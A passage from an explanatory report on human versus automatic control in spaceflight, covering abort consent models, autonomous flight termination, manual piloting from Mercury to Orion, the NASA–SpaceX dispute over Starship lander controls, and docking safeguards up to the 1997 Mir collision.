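- The alarm is false and the person rejects it, so the crew stay on a healthy rocket. The model counts this as certain survival.
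- The alarm is false but the person approves the abort anyway, and the crew survive with probability *a₀*.

Weighting these results by their chances and subtracting *a₀* gives the condition under which asking saves more lives:

(1 − *p*) · *d* · (1 − *a₀*) > *p* · (*a₀* − *aₜ*)

The left side is the benefit of asking, which is sparing the crew an unnecessary and dangerous abort, and the right side is the harm from the delay in a real emergency. This example uses *p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.9 and *a₀* = 0.95. The last value is a realistic design target, since NASA required Boeing and SpaceX to show at least a 95 percent chance of surviving an abort in every ten-second stretch of the climb. The benefit of asking is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0225.

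Suppose first that the rocket is about to explode and the wait cuts survival to 0.50. The expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.225, which is ten times the benefit of asking. The crew has a 95 percent chance of surviving if the system acts at once and about a 75 percent chance if it asks. Now suppose the problem develops slowly and the wait cuts survival only to 0.94. The expected loss falls to 0.005, so asking is better and raises overall survival from 95 to nearly 97 percent. With these numbers, the system should ask only if the wait cuts survival by less than 4.5 percentage points.

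In the fast case, asking is better only when *p* falls below one in eleven, which means more than ten false alarms for every true one. Above that threshold, even a person who is very good at spotting false alarms cannot make up for the lost time. In the slow case, the advantage of asking depends heavily on the model's assumption that the person never rejects a true alarm. If a crew who reject one always die, and the person makes this mistake in 5 percent of real emergencies, the expected loss rises by 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.94, or 0.0235, to a total of 0.0285, and acting at once is better again. Asking is better only if the error rate stays below about 4 percent.

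The model leaves out the value of the mission, which a false abort usually ends. Including it would strengthen the case for asking. The model also treats *d* as fixed, but in practice a longer wait gives people more time to compare instruments, so *d* rises as *aₜ* falls. In the first second or two after an alarm, *d* may be close to zero for most people, in which case asking would gain nothing.

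Gemini 6A fits the model with different values. If Stafford was right about the oxygen, *a₀* was very low, so an unnecessary ejection would have been extremely dangerous. The engines had already stopped and the astronauts could feel whether the rocket was moving, so Schirra had a good chance of recognising a false alarm. These conditions favoured a human decision, although Schirra still took a serious risk, because he would have had very little time to act if the rocket had come loose.

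The share of alarms that are true also depends on how often the rocket fails. A detector might catch every failure but give a false alarm on one healthy flight in a hundred. On a rocket that fails half the time, as the Mercury-Atlas did, 99 percent of its alarms would be true, but only about a third would be on a rocket that fails once in 200 flights. Herbella and colleagues count more than 110 Atlas flights over 28 years since the last failure that would have put a crew in immediate danger. As rockets improve, a larger share of an unchanged detector's alarms are false, and designers have to reduce its false alarms just to keep *p* where it was.

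They usually do this by checking more sensors, which takes far less time than asking a person. The Saturn V's computer checked its guidance platform every 25 milliseconds. After three bad readings in a row, it turned to a second set of sensors for three more. The prototype for the Atlas V signalled an abort only after readings from several sensors had stayed outside their limits for a set period. A machine can make such checks in a fraction of a second, while *aₜ* is still almost equal to *a₀*.

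Apollo crews gave a kind of consent before launch. They trained on the limits that would trigger an automatic abort, then set the switches that enabled it while the rocket stood on the pad. They had time to examine this rule for a class of emergencies before agreeing to it, and the system would not need their approval again if one occurred.

### Destroying a rocket with people on board

A flight termination system protects people who never agreed to take part in the launch. On each powered stage of the Saturn V, duplicate equipment could close the engine valves and then detonate charges that split the propellant tanks and dispersed the fuel. The range's Air Force commander had authority over the range. NASA's flight crew had no veto, and giving them one would have been strange, because they would have had to weigh their own lives against those of people on the ground.

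Mercury already used the sequence that NASA now requires (clause 4.7.1.5), in which the capsule escapes before the explosives detonate. When the ground sent a destruct command, ASIS shut down the engines and started the abort, while a timer delayed arming the explosives for three seconds. This happened in an uncrewed test in April 1961, when the Atlas failed, the range sent the destruct command, and the capsule escaped undamaged. The delay increases the risk to the public, however, since a rocket travelling at one kilometre per second covers three kilometres in that time. Engineers have to weigh this risk against the time the crew needs to escape.

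Public safety took absolute priority on the Shuttle, whose solid boosters carried destruct charges even though the crew had no way to escape them during the first two minutes of flight. A NASA practice note, *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*, warned that poor design or testing could make such charges detonate early and possibly kill the crew.

For decades, range safety officers made the destruct decision themselves. For the Saturn V, they had radar plots, telemetry, television pictures and a screen of vertical wires through which an observer watched the rocket leave the pad. *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics* lists the drawbacks of the traditional method, including the cost of the radar network, the need for a clear line of sight, and the delay from communications and human reaction. Newer rockets carry an autonomous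 flight termination system, which compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that people set before launch and destroys the rocket if it breaks them.

NASA (2021) describes a system of this kind whose rules were based on the types of rule human safety officers already used. It has two redundant units, each with its own redundant sensors, and either unit can terminate the flight. Before relying on it, engineers ran it on 13 Falcon 9 flights in shadow mode, where it made decisions but could not carry them out. This lets engineers look for false alarms on real flights without risking the rocket, much as NASA had done with ASIS in 1960.

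Automating the decision to destroy a rocket can remove the delay in deciding, but the rocket may still take too long to break up. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control on its first full test flight, in April 2023, its autonomous system "automatically issued a destruct command", according to the company's account in Aerospace America. The explosives did not work quickly enough, and the rocket broke up well after the command.

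On a crewed rocket, a destruct system that fires by accident is a worse problem than one that fails to fire. In a March 2023 technical bulletin, NASA found that termination units built for uncrewed rockets lacked standard protections against accidental firing in flight. Their designers had worked to Space Force requirements, which aim to protect the public and the ground crew. With nobody on board, an accidental explosion high above the sea would destroy only the rocket and its cargo, so the designers had focused on making sure the system would fire when commanded. With a crew on board, an accidental firing could destroy the rocket before the escape system acted.

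Adding a second destruct unit, the usual remedy for unreliable equipment, makes accidental firing more likely. Suppose each unit has one chance in a thousand of failing to fire when it should, and one in a thousand of firing by mistake. If either unit can destroy the rocket and their faults are independent, the chance that both fail to fire drops to one in a million, but the chance of an accidental explosion nearly doubles, to about two in a thousand. NASA therefore wants each unit to have its own protection against accidental firing, for example several barriers in series that must all be removed before current can reach the explosives. If firing would directly kill the crew, NASA requires a design that can have any two faults without firing.

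The range's rules already require some of these barriers, but only while they protect people on the ground. The Space Force requires a switch that keeps the system disarmed, but it allows the switch to be in ground equipment and lets the launch team remove it once workers have left the site. It also doesn't require anyone to monitor the barriers to the fire command during flight. NASA's bulletin points out that one barrier may therefore fail unnoticed, leaving the rocket with less protection than its crew and controllers believe it has, until a second failure sets off the charges.

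The software is also biased toward destroying the rocket. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) studied the only autonomous system that the Space Force had approved. Designers of software for uncrewed rockets generally prefer that an unrecoverable error destroy the rocket rather than disable the software, which would leave the public unprotected. Many such errors can therefore destroy the rocket on their own. For crewed missions, NASA generally requires that no single fault be able to do this. A crewed version also needs to delay destruction so the crew can escape, and it has to work with the abort system, which adds software and more ways for the two systems to interfere with each other.

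NASA tells programs to assess whether people should be able to monitor, command or override the termination software at each stage of a launch. The crew would be poorly placed to hold an override because they have a stake in the decision. A range officer would be more impartial, but waiting for the officer's approval would bring back the communication and reaction delays that automation was meant to remove.

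## Manual control of the flight path

NASA requires that crews be able to fly their spacecraft by hand (clause 4.5.1). Flying by hand has meant anything from shifting a computer's landing target to opening thruster valves with a lever. A crew that can bypass more of the equipment can survive more kinds of failure, but the vehicle is harder to fly without that equipment's help.

### Degrees of manual control

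An automatic spacecraft estimates where it is and how fast it is moving (navigation), plans a path (guidance), and then follows that path (flight control). A crew can step in at different points in this process.

The lightest form of control is to choose a target and leave the rest to the computer. This helps if the computer is heading for a bad place, such as a boulder field, but not if its navigation is wrong, because it will then miss the new target by as much as it would have missed the old one.

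A pilot can also command a speed or a turning rate, which a computer carries out. When the pilot pushes the stick, the vehicle turns at a set rate, and when the pilot lets go, the computer stops the turn. This protects against a guidance error, because the pilot can steer by what they see through the window. But the pilot still depends on the flight control software, so the stick may do nothing if every computer runs the same faulty program.

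In the most direct form of control, the pilot fires the thrusters through wiring or linkages that bypass the main computer. This works even if the computer fails or a software fault affects all the computers. But the pilot has to do everything. Space has no air to slow a turn, so each firing leaves the vehicle rotating until the pilot fires the opposite thruster for just as long.

A crew can also get around a common software fault by switching to a backup program that different people wrote. The crew keeps the computer's help but has to trust that the second program doesn't contain the same mistake.

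### Mercury and Vostok

Engineers designed the Mercury capsule to run mostly by itself, with the astronaut as a backup, because nobody knew how well a person would function in space. The astronaut could turn the capsule but could change its orbit only by firing the braking rockets that brought it home. The direction the capsule pointed when the rockets fired largely determined where it landed.

Mercury had four control modes. The automatic mode used gyroscopes and horizon sensors, and could hold the capsule within one degree of the right direction for the braking burn. In fly-by-wire mode, the astronaut's stick worked electrical switches that fired the automatic system's thrusters. A small movement fired thrusters with one pound of thrust, and a large one added thrusters with 24 pounds. Pushing the stick too far could waste fuel, so engineers later added a switch that locked out the large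 thrusters.

In manual proportional mode, the stick moved valves through a mechanical linkage, so it worked without electricity. This mode had separate thrusters and fuel, and the thrusters responded slowly, which made fine control difficult. The fourth mode let the astronaut set a turning rate, which gyroscopes and electronics held. It shared the proportional mode's fuel supply and used too much for ordinary work in orbit, and engineers left it off the last Mercury flight. On that flight, in May 1963, the automatic system lost power, and Gordon Cooper used the mechanical linkage to hold the capsule steady during the braking burn.

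Soviet engineers had the same doubts about people in space and restricted the pilot. Vostok, which carried Yuri Gagarin around the Earth in April 1961, flew automatically, and a three-digit code locked its manual controls. The designers feared that weightlessness might disorient a cosmonaut or drive him mad. They put the code in a sealed envelope in the cabin. A cosmonaut who could open it and enter the digits was presumably fit to fly, and the envelope meant he could use the controls even if the automation failed while he was out of radio contact.

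The lock restricted the pilot, whereas Mercury's switches let the pilot bypass the automation. It protected against a confused pilot but would delay manual control in an emergency. Several people involved in the flight seem to have thought the protection wasn't worth the delay, because they told Gagarin the code before launch. He didn't need it. But in March 1965 the automatic orientation system failed on Voskhod 2, a modified Vostok, and Pavel Belyayev lined the ship up by hand for the braking burn. It landed in a forest, hundreds of kilometres off target, and both cosmonauts survived.

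### Apollo's final descent

During descent to the Moon, an Apollo commander could intervene in two ways. When the surface came into view, the computer displayed an angle that he used with marks on the window to find the landing target. He could move the target by clicking his hand controller. For the last few hundred feet, he switched to a mode in which the hand controller set how fast the lander tilted, and each click of a separate switch changed its rate of descent by one foot per second. The computer carried out these commands by firing the thrusters and adjusting the engine. Tilting the lander pushed it sideways, so he could fly across the surface to a better spot.

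Neil Armstrong took manual control on Apollo 11 when the computer was steering the lander toward a crater surrounded by boulders. The guidance system was working, but it had no sensor that could detect boulders. The five commanders who landed after him also took manual control, so no crew ever landed using the fully automatic program.

All six commanders still steered through the computer. If it had failed, a simpler guidance system could have returned the crew to orbit, but the plan did not call for them to land with it. Apollo's landing record therefore supports giving pilots control over guidance, but it is weak evidence for bypassing the computer altogether, since nobody landed that way.

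### The Shuttle's two sets of software

In the Shuttle's control-stick steering mode, the pilot's stick set how fast the vehicle pitched or rolled, and the flight software moved the control surfaces and fired the thrusters. Commanders normally used this mode for the last minutes before landing. It let them leave the path that guidance had calculated, but they could not bypass the computers, because the stick had no mechanical connection to the control surfaces.

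Four of the Shuttle's computers ran identical copies of the primary program during launch and re-entry, so a mistake in that program could affect all four. NASA therefore loaded a fifth computer with a different contractor's backup program, which could fly the ascent and re-entry. The commander or pilot could engage it by pressing a button on the hand controller.

NASA left this decision to people. Software that switched to the backup automatically would have needed to recognise reliably that four agreeing computers were all wrong, and a mistake in that software could have put a healthy Shuttle under the control of a program with fewer functions. But the crew might have had only seconds to make the same judgment. No crew ever engaged the backup in flight, so it was never tested in a real failure. NASA did call off the first Shuttle launch attempt, on 10 April 1981, because of a timing mismatch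 between the primary computers and the backup, and the flight left two days later.

This table compares these controls with those of Crew Dragon and Orion, the capsules that NASA astronauts have flown most recently.

| Control | What the crew command | What still has to work | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, manual proportional | Thrust, through a linkage | Manual thrusters and fuel | Autopilot fault or loss of electricity |
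| Mercury, fly-by-wire | Thruster firings | Electricity, automatic system's thrusters and fuel | Autopilot fault |
| Mercury, rate control | Turning rate | Electricity, gyroscopes, manual fuel | Autopilot fault or loss of automatic system's fuel |
| Vostok, after unlocking | Direction of the ship | Electricity and thrusters | Failure of automatic orientation |
| Apollo, target shift | Landing point | Navigation, guidance and flight control | Bad landing site |
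| Apollo, final descent | Tilt and rate of descent | Main computer | Bad landing site or guidance error |
| Shuttle, control-stick steering | Turning rate | Flight control software | Guidance error |
| Shuttle, backup software | A change of program | Fifth computer and its program | Primary computer failure or common software fault |
| Crew Dragon, touchscreens | Direction and movement | Screens and flight computers | Guidance error |
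| Orion, hand controllers | Direction and movement | Flight computers | Guidance error |

### Orion's piloting tests

Orion has physical hand controllers, and its separate backup software covers some of the computer failures that hand-flying cannot. Astronauts first flew Orion in space on Artemis II, which launched on 1 April 2026. About three hours after launch, the crew switched the capsule to manual mode and flew it by hand for 70 minutes near the rocket's spent upper stage (NASA, 2026). According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*, they approached the stage and backed away from it while mission control monitored the capsule, and Orion then made an automated burn to leave the area.

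Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns manually flying the Artemis II capsule for 41 minutes on the evening of 4 April, on the way to the Moon. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4* records that they tried two thruster modes. One had six degrees of freedom, so they could turn the capsule and move it in any direction at the same time. The other had three. It gave the pilot less control but could save fuel, according to Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026).

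Mission managers cancelled a repeat of the test that Reid Wiseman and Victor Glover were due to fly on 8 April. It would have been the third session of hand-flying, counting the one in Earth orbit. Pressure had risen earlier in part of the system that feeds oxidiser to the service module's engines, and controllers wanted to study the problem before the capsule returned to Earth. Hand-flying would have kept changing the capsule's orientation and disturbed the measurements, according to Starlust's *Artemis II mission update*. Because of the cancellation, engineers did not hear from a second pair of pilots about how Orion handles in deep space.

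The two completed sessions showed that a trained crew could fly an Orion that was working properly, at least in calm conditions. The pilots knew when they would take over and were not responding to a failure. Such a demonstration tests the controls far better than it tests how a crew would use them in an emergency.

### Crew Dragon's touchscreens and its waiver

SpaceX at first wanted Crew Dragon to have only touchscreens, with a limited set of flight commands. NASA wanted something closer to the joysticks of earlier spacecraft. According to an Ars Technica account quoted in The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026), Garrett Reisman, by then at SpaceX, helped broker a compromise that let crews fly by hand using on-screen controls. Douglas Hurley tried these controls on the first crewed flight, in 2020.

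NASA had to give Dragon a waiver from its manual control requirement, even though crews can fly the capsule by hand near a space station. The requirement covers every phase of a mission except the early climb through the atmosphere.

SpaceX could support its request with flight experience, because it had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before it carried people (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, 2026). The record since then has been good. Every Dragon docking with the station has been autonomous, according to Tribou in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*. NASA certified the capsule in November 2020, and SpaceX had flown 12 crewed missions for the agency by March 2026, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

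The cargo flights were less like the crewed ones than this suggests. The original cargo Dragon stopped near the station, where astronauts caught it with a robotic arm instead of having it dock. Before SpaceX carried astronauts, Dragon had approached the station and re-entered automatically on about twenty visits, but it had docked automatically only once, on an uncrewed flight in March 2019. If a docking went wrong, a Dragon crew could also usually stop or back away and spend hours deciding what to do next.

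### The dispute over the Starship lander

NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build rival landers for its Artemis missions under the Human Landing System program. SpaceX's lander is a version of its Starship spacecraft. Each company designs and owns its lander and sells NASA the landing as a service, but NASA remains responsible for the crew's safety, as the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* points out.

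On 10 March 2026, NASA's internal auditor, the Inspector General, published report IG-26-004 on the lander contracts. The auditors wrote that NASA's human rating requires a way for the crew to take manual control "during all phases of flight" (quoted in The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*). They called manual control part of an essential strategy for keeping the crew alive. They also found that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the company was "meeting the intent" of the requirement.

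That wording suggests that SpaceX gives its crew some control, but not enough for NASA. The exact design is not public, and Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) reports that NASA and the companies have said little about their work on the landers. Intent matters here because, under NASA's standard, choosing among landing sites calculated by guidance does not count as manual control. Apollo's tilt and descent controls, which bypassed guidance, would probably meet NASA's minimum, but its adjustable landing target would not.

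SpaceX had told NASA that it accepted the requirement. The auditors noted the company's "stated acknowledgment and commitment" (quoted in *NASA and SpaceX remain at odds over Starship's manual lunar landing controls*, 2026), but reported that NASA's tracking of the manual control risk showed "a worsening trend". According to New Space Economy, NASA had also lent the lander companies specialists, who helped with manual control design, among other subjects.

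The auditors worried mainly about timing. At a critical design review, a project shows that its design is complete enough to build and test in full. The auditors warned that if NASA and SpaceX had not agreed on a solution by then, the review could "lock in automation as the only available landing method". Avoiding that would mean late design changes and more delay. Manual landing affects the displays, the crew's view of the ground, the flight software, and the fuel reserve for hovering while a pilot looks for a clear spot, all of which cost far less to change before the cabin is built.

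Delay also weakens NASA's position. Before the review, the agency can insist on a different design at moderate cost. Afterwards, it may have to choose between postponing a Moon landing and waiving the requirement. The auditors judged that the delay made SpaceX more likely to request a waiver to protect the schedule. Turner (2026) argues in *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* that NASA's arrangement with the companies is good for tracking their progress but gives it little leverage in technical disputes about human rating. NASA's independent authorities could still refuse a waiver by withholding the required sign-offs, but they would be doing so late in an expensive program.

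Dragon's waiver is an awkward precedent for Starship, which will have far less flight history in the place where it has to work. The Inspector General recommended that NASA review what its Commercial Crew Program, which oversees Dragon, had learned from the waiver and apply any lessons to the landers, and NASA agreed. NASA could use such a review to justify another waiver or to explain why the first one doesn't apply.

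Blue Origin had not made its key decisions on manual control of its lander, Blue Moon, when the auditors reported, so there was no comparable dispute. The company can still build in the controls NASA wants without undoing much work if it makes those decisions before its own critical design review.

### The case for automation

Starship will stand 171 feet tall on the Moon, more than seven times the height of the Apollo lander, with its crew near the top. Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, but NASA's limit for the landed vehicle's tilt is 8 degrees, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). The lander could also tip over if it is still moving sideways at touchdown. A pilot high above the ground, looking through dust and long shadows, would find it hard to judge a slope to within a few degrees. In 1971 David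 Scott landed Apollo 15 by hand, partly on the rim of a small crater, and the lander came to rest tilted by about 11 degrees, which would exceed Starship's limit. Apollo's computer could not measure slopes either, but a modern lander can scan the ground with lasers and cameras as it descends.

SpaceX also has more experience than any other company in landing rockets without a pilot. On 14 November 2026, it caught a Starship upper stage returning from orbit for the first time, using two mechanical arms on its launch tower. Greenwood (2026) reports in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that the booster from the same launch lost engine power too early, and its guidance system steered it away from the tower toward the Gulf of Mexico. Software can abandon a bad landing faster than a person can. China's robotic landers have also chosen their own safe landing spots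 on the Moon several times.

Engineers can test automation without risking anyone. SpaceX and Blue Origin must both land an uncrewed vehicle on the Moon before they carry astronauts, and those landings will test the automatic system, but the first full test of a hand-flown lunar landing would have people on board. Manual controls also add software, mode changes, and the chance that a crew will take over from a system that was working properly. An untrained pilot could be more dangerous with full authority than with none, and GAO warned in 2025 that Starship's delays might leave astronauts without enough time or suitable facilities to train on the lander's controls, according to The Space Review.

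### The case for a manual backup

One successful test landing is weak evidence that a lander is safe. A lander that crashed once in every four attempts would have a 75 percent chance of passing a single demonstration. NASA's threshold for losing a crew during lunar operations is 1 in 40. SpaceX would need 119 successful landings in a row to show with 95 percent confidence, from test flights alone, that the chance of a crash is lower than that. New Space Economy reports that current estimates, which don't rely on flights alone, put Starship within the threshold. But a manual backup is most useful for failures that engineers haven't thought of, and the models behind those estimates don't include them.

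SpaceX's experience landing rockets on Earth applies only partly to the Moon. Its rockets use satellite navigation to return to prepared sites whose positions are known precisely, while a lunar lander has to work out its position and speed from its own sensors over rough ground. Robert Kelso, a former Shuttle flight director, treats navigation during descent as one of the hardest engineering problems of a lunar landing. In *Landing is only the beginning* (2026), he argues for designing landers around sensor failures as well as normal performance. Two uncrewed landers built by Intuitive Machines tipped over at touchdown, in 2024 and 2025, after problems with the instruments that measured their height. A window gives a pilot a source of information that doesn't fail in the same way as a laser altimeter, although dust could interfere with both.

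A lander crew also has fewer ways to escape a failure than a Dragon crew. They can't hold their position near the surface for hours, because hovering burns fuel. They might abort to orbit, but a Starship crew would have to do so in the same vehicle that had just malfunctioned, whereas Apollo had a separate ascent stage with its own engine. NASA has no way to rescue them. Manual control has already proved useful on one commercial capsule, Boeing's Starliner, whose crew used it to cope with failed thrusters in 2024.

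How often crews take over from working automation affects which case is stronger. Let *f* be the chance that an automatic landing will fail unless someone steps in, and *r* the share of those failures that the crew would correct. Let *u* be the chance that they take over when the automation was fine, and *q* the extra risk of a crash when they do. A manual backup makes landings safer on balance if

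*f* · *r* > (1 − *f*) · *u* · *q*

Suppose the automation fails once in 100 landings and the crew would save half of those landings by taking over. If the crew also takes over needlessly once in 20 landings, manual control is worth having as long as flying by hand adds less than about a 10 percent risk of failure. If they take over every time, the added risk has to stay below about half a percent. The commanders of all six Apollo Moon landings took over, so designers should not assume that crews will leave the controls alone.

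Judging by these numbers, which are only illustrative, the choice of control seems to matter as much as whether to have one. A pilot who flies as Apollo's commanders did, with a computer keeping the vehicle steady, probably adds little risk and can correct a guidance error. Direct control of the thrusters would cover more failures, but a 171-foot lander might be nearly impossible to balance that way. Independent backup software like the Shuttle's looks like the better protection against a software fault common to all the computers. The stronger argument is therefore for manual control of guidance on Starship, with automatic landing as the normal method and enough training to keep *q* small. This kind of control doesn't require a joystick, but a touchscreen would have to stay usable while the vehicle shakes and the pilot is looking outside.

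### Developments since March 2026

NASA changed its plans two weeks before the Inspector General reported. Artemis III, once meant to be the first landing, is now a 2027 test in Earth orbit, in which Orion will dock with one or both landers. The first landing moved to Artemis IV, in 2028. The new plan gives NASA more time to settle the dispute, but a docking test in Earth orbit can't show whether a crew could take over during a descent to the Moon.

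In May, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* reported that NASA and SpaceX still disagreed about the crew's ability to override automated systems during descent. Starship's critical design review was due in August 2026. By early December, neither NASA nor SpaceX had publicly announced an agreement on manual control or a waiver.

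Creech, the manager of NASA's lander program, also left the matter open in *NASA’S Human Landing System*, a status talk at a conference in autumn 2026. He listed tests of Starship with crew members taking part and the construction of a realistic cabin, but did not mention manual control. In his talk, Blue Origin's critical design review and final flight software release were still to come. NASA has not chosen which lander will fly Artemis IV and plans to wait until testing makes the choice clear, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). With two candidates, NASA has some leverage that it lacked when Starship was the only lander for the first mission, because it could favour the company that gives its crew adequate control. That leverage will shrink if only one lander is ready in time.

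## Docking: commands to hold, retreat and abort

An uncrewed cargo ship flying to a space station could kill the station's crew. The crew can control the ship only by radio, using the commands its designers allowed. Europe gave station crews a few fixed commands for its cargo ship, while Russia also gave its cosmonauts a way to steer.

### How a ship approaches a station

In *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come*, Lane (2015) traces the approach rules for the International Space Station to the mid-1990s, when Europe and Japan proposed cargo ships for it. The rules rely on an imaginary region around the station called the approach ellipsoid. Before entering it, a ship aims for a point away from the station, on a path that stays safe for 24 hours. If its engines fail, the ship drifts past the station, and controllers have a day to work out what to do.

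Closer in, the ship flies along a corridor that engineers have analysed in advance. Leaving the corridor is reason enough to send the ship away, because nobody has checked what its next movement outside it might lead to.

The ship also pauses at hold points. It has to change sensors on the way in, because the station's structure blocks satellite navigation signals nearby, and the pauses give people time to decide whether it should continue. According to Garguilo's *International Space Station Requirement Verification for Commercial Visiting Vehicles*, NASA checks a commercial ship against a table of conditions before letting it approach. NASA then makes a go or no-go decision before each critical phase, and uses the ship's telemetry to check the figures for every engine burn near the station.

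A ship at a hold point stays there until someone tells it to go on, unlike a launch countdown, which continues unless someone stops it. If people disagree or need more time, the ship waits, as long as its propellant lasts. Hold points also give controllers a natural place to hand over command. Visiting ships have their own control centres, and Lane notes that command has to be unified before the critical event. For commercial ships, NASA's flight director leads joint operations.

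### The Automated Transfer Vehicle

The European Space Agency (ESA) designed its Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a 20.7-tonne cargo ship that first flew in 2008, to dock without a pilot. Astronauts on the station could not steer it, but ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* lists four commands they could use to interrupt its approach. HOLD stopped the ship and RETREAT moved it back. ESCAPE sent it away from the station, and ABORT did the same through separate hardware and software, in case the main computers had failed. NASA's minimum for such vehicles is three commands (clause 4.6.1).

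The crew had no window with a direct view of the ATV. During the last half hour, from about 250 metres out, they watched it on a video screen and checked its alignment against a target on its nose. If something went wrong more than 20 metres away, their main job was to tell controllers in Toulouse, France, who had more data and still had time to use it. Within 20 metres, the crew could send the ATV away themselves. They also had to approve the last few metres before Toulouse sent the command to proceed.

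Engineers can test four commands at many points along a corridor and with many kinds of failure, but a joystick allows too many combinations of thrust and timing to test this way. A command to leave also requires less of the person sending it. A pilot who is steering has to keep estimating distance, speed and sideways drift, while an astronaut sending a ship away only has to see that it has left the corridor. The ship then carries out the manoeuvre itself, so it doesn't matter much if the video cuts out a second later.

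The disadvantage is that the crew can't complete a docking if the automation fails. If the ATV's automation had failed permanently, the ship would have had to leave with its cargo. HOLD also depends on working navigation, because the ship has to keep measuring and correcting its position. If navigation has failed, leaving is safer than waiting.

A crew watching a screen may miss a fault, so ESA also put a monitoring unit on the ATV. The ship's main computer consisted of three identical machines that ran the same software and checked one another. Bayt warned that such designs protect against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the shared program. ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) describes a separate Monitoring and Safing Unit, which continuously compared the ship's position and the main computer's performance with preset data. If the unit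 detected a critical failure or an unsafe situation, it cut off the main system, started a collision avoidance manoeuvre, and then turned the ship toward the Sun so that the solar panels could keep it powered.

The monitor had its own computers, software, batteries, thrusters and trajectory sensors, and shared only propellant with the main system. If it had relied on the main navigation sensors, it could not have detected a false position reported by them, and if it had relied on the main thrusters, it could not have moved the spacecraft away when they failed.

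The monitor's software was also small, at 15,000 lines, compared with about a million in all the ATV's computers. It had to track the ship, detect danger and move the ship away, but it did not have to carry out the docking. ESA kept it short so that engineers could test all of it, and a second company checked the code and tried to break it.

The monitor, the crew and the controllers in Toulouse could each start the escape without the others' consent. The crew had a big red button for this in the station's Zvezda module, according to Universe Today. Suppose each party independently overlooks one real danger in ten. The ship then stays on course only when all three overlook the danger, which happens in one of every thousand dangerous approaches. If the monitor and the crew had to agree instead, a lapse by either would block the escape, and the ship would stay on course in 190 of every thousand.

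Letting each party act alone produces more false alarms. If each wrongly sends the ship away on one approach in fifty, about 6 percent of approaches end needlessly. But a needless escape only uses propellant and time, and nobody is on board to be hurt. In the earlier model of launch aborts, asking for consent was worthwhile because it spared the crew a dangerous escape. Here the escape is nearly harmless, so asking adds delay with almost no safety benefit.

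ESA expected that the monitor would never take control on a normal flight, so it needed a deliberate test to see the monitor work in space. In March 2008, controllers had the first ATV perform the escape at a safe distance before it approached the station. ESA reported that the monitor commanded the ship as expected. Controllers then restored the main computers.

### TORU and the tests of 1997

Russia's Progress cargo ships normally dock automatically using Kurs, a radar system with equipment on both the ship and the station. The backup is TORU, which lets a cosmonaut in the station pilot the ship remotely with two hand controllers. A radio link carries the commands to the ship's thrusters, and a camera on the ship sends back a picture, so the cosmonaut steers from the ship's point of view.

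According to Ellis (2000) in *Collision in Space*, Russia wanted more from TORU in 1997 because each Progress used up a set of Kurs equipment, which was made in Ukraine, and Russia faced a 400 percent price rise after the Soviet Union broke up. Flight rules required crews to abandon a docking if Kurs failed more than one kilometre from the station, and in earlier TORU dockings cosmonauts had taken over within 200 metres. Controllers now wanted to know whether TORU could work from much farther away.

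In a trial on 4 March 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, was to take control of a Progress cargo ship when it was eight kilometres away. No picture appeared on his screen. He abandoned the docking and steered the ship clear using what he and his crewmates could see through the windows. Their guesses of how close it came to the station ranged from 30 to 200 metres.

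Controllers suspected that the Kurs radar might have interfered with the video. For the next test they switched the radar off, which also left the crew without measurements of distance and closing speed.

### The collision with Mir

The second test, on 25 June 1997, used the cargo ship Progress M-34. According to NASA's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report*, the test was meant to find out whether a cosmonaut could dock a ship manually without data on range or closing speed. Tsibliyev took control six kilometres out, when the ship was already closing at an estimated 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5.

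Tsibliyev had to judge distance by comparing the size of Mir's image with a grid on the screen. The ship was approaching from above, so the station appeared against moving clouds. In an account published by NASA, American astronaut Michael Foale, who was aboard the station, said the image "didn't change in size very fast". Tsibliyev had not practised on a simulator for at least four months, and controllers had told him to save propellant. The crew were out of radio contact with Moscow when the ship hit.

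Tsibliyev realised the ship was coming in too fast when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before impact. He braked continuously and tried to push it to one side, but it struck Mir's Spektr module at about three metres per second and punctured the hull. The crew had about 28 minutes before falling air pressure would have forced them to leave. They closed the module's hatch after 11 minutes, and Mir lost 35 percent of its generating capacity.

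If the braking was steady, these figures imply that the ship was moving at a little over five metres per second when braking began and needed about 365 metres to stop. The inputs are rounded, so the true distance could have been anywhere from 300 to 500 metres. Based on the 365-metre estimate, he needed to begin braking about 20 seconds sooner.

Valery Ryumin, a senior official at Energia, the company that ran Mir, mainly blamed the commander, Tsibliyev. Ryumin told NASA that Tsibliyev had begun braking late and failed to cancel the ship's sideways motion (*Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR*, 1997). He said that at 400 metres, with the ship moving too fast, Tsibliyev had continued the approach rather than "act to ensure safety". By the estimate above, stopping might still have been possible then. But this criticism assumes that Tsibliyev knew the speed, when he was working from a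 small image on a screen and did not have the telemetry and video that Ryumin could study afterwards.

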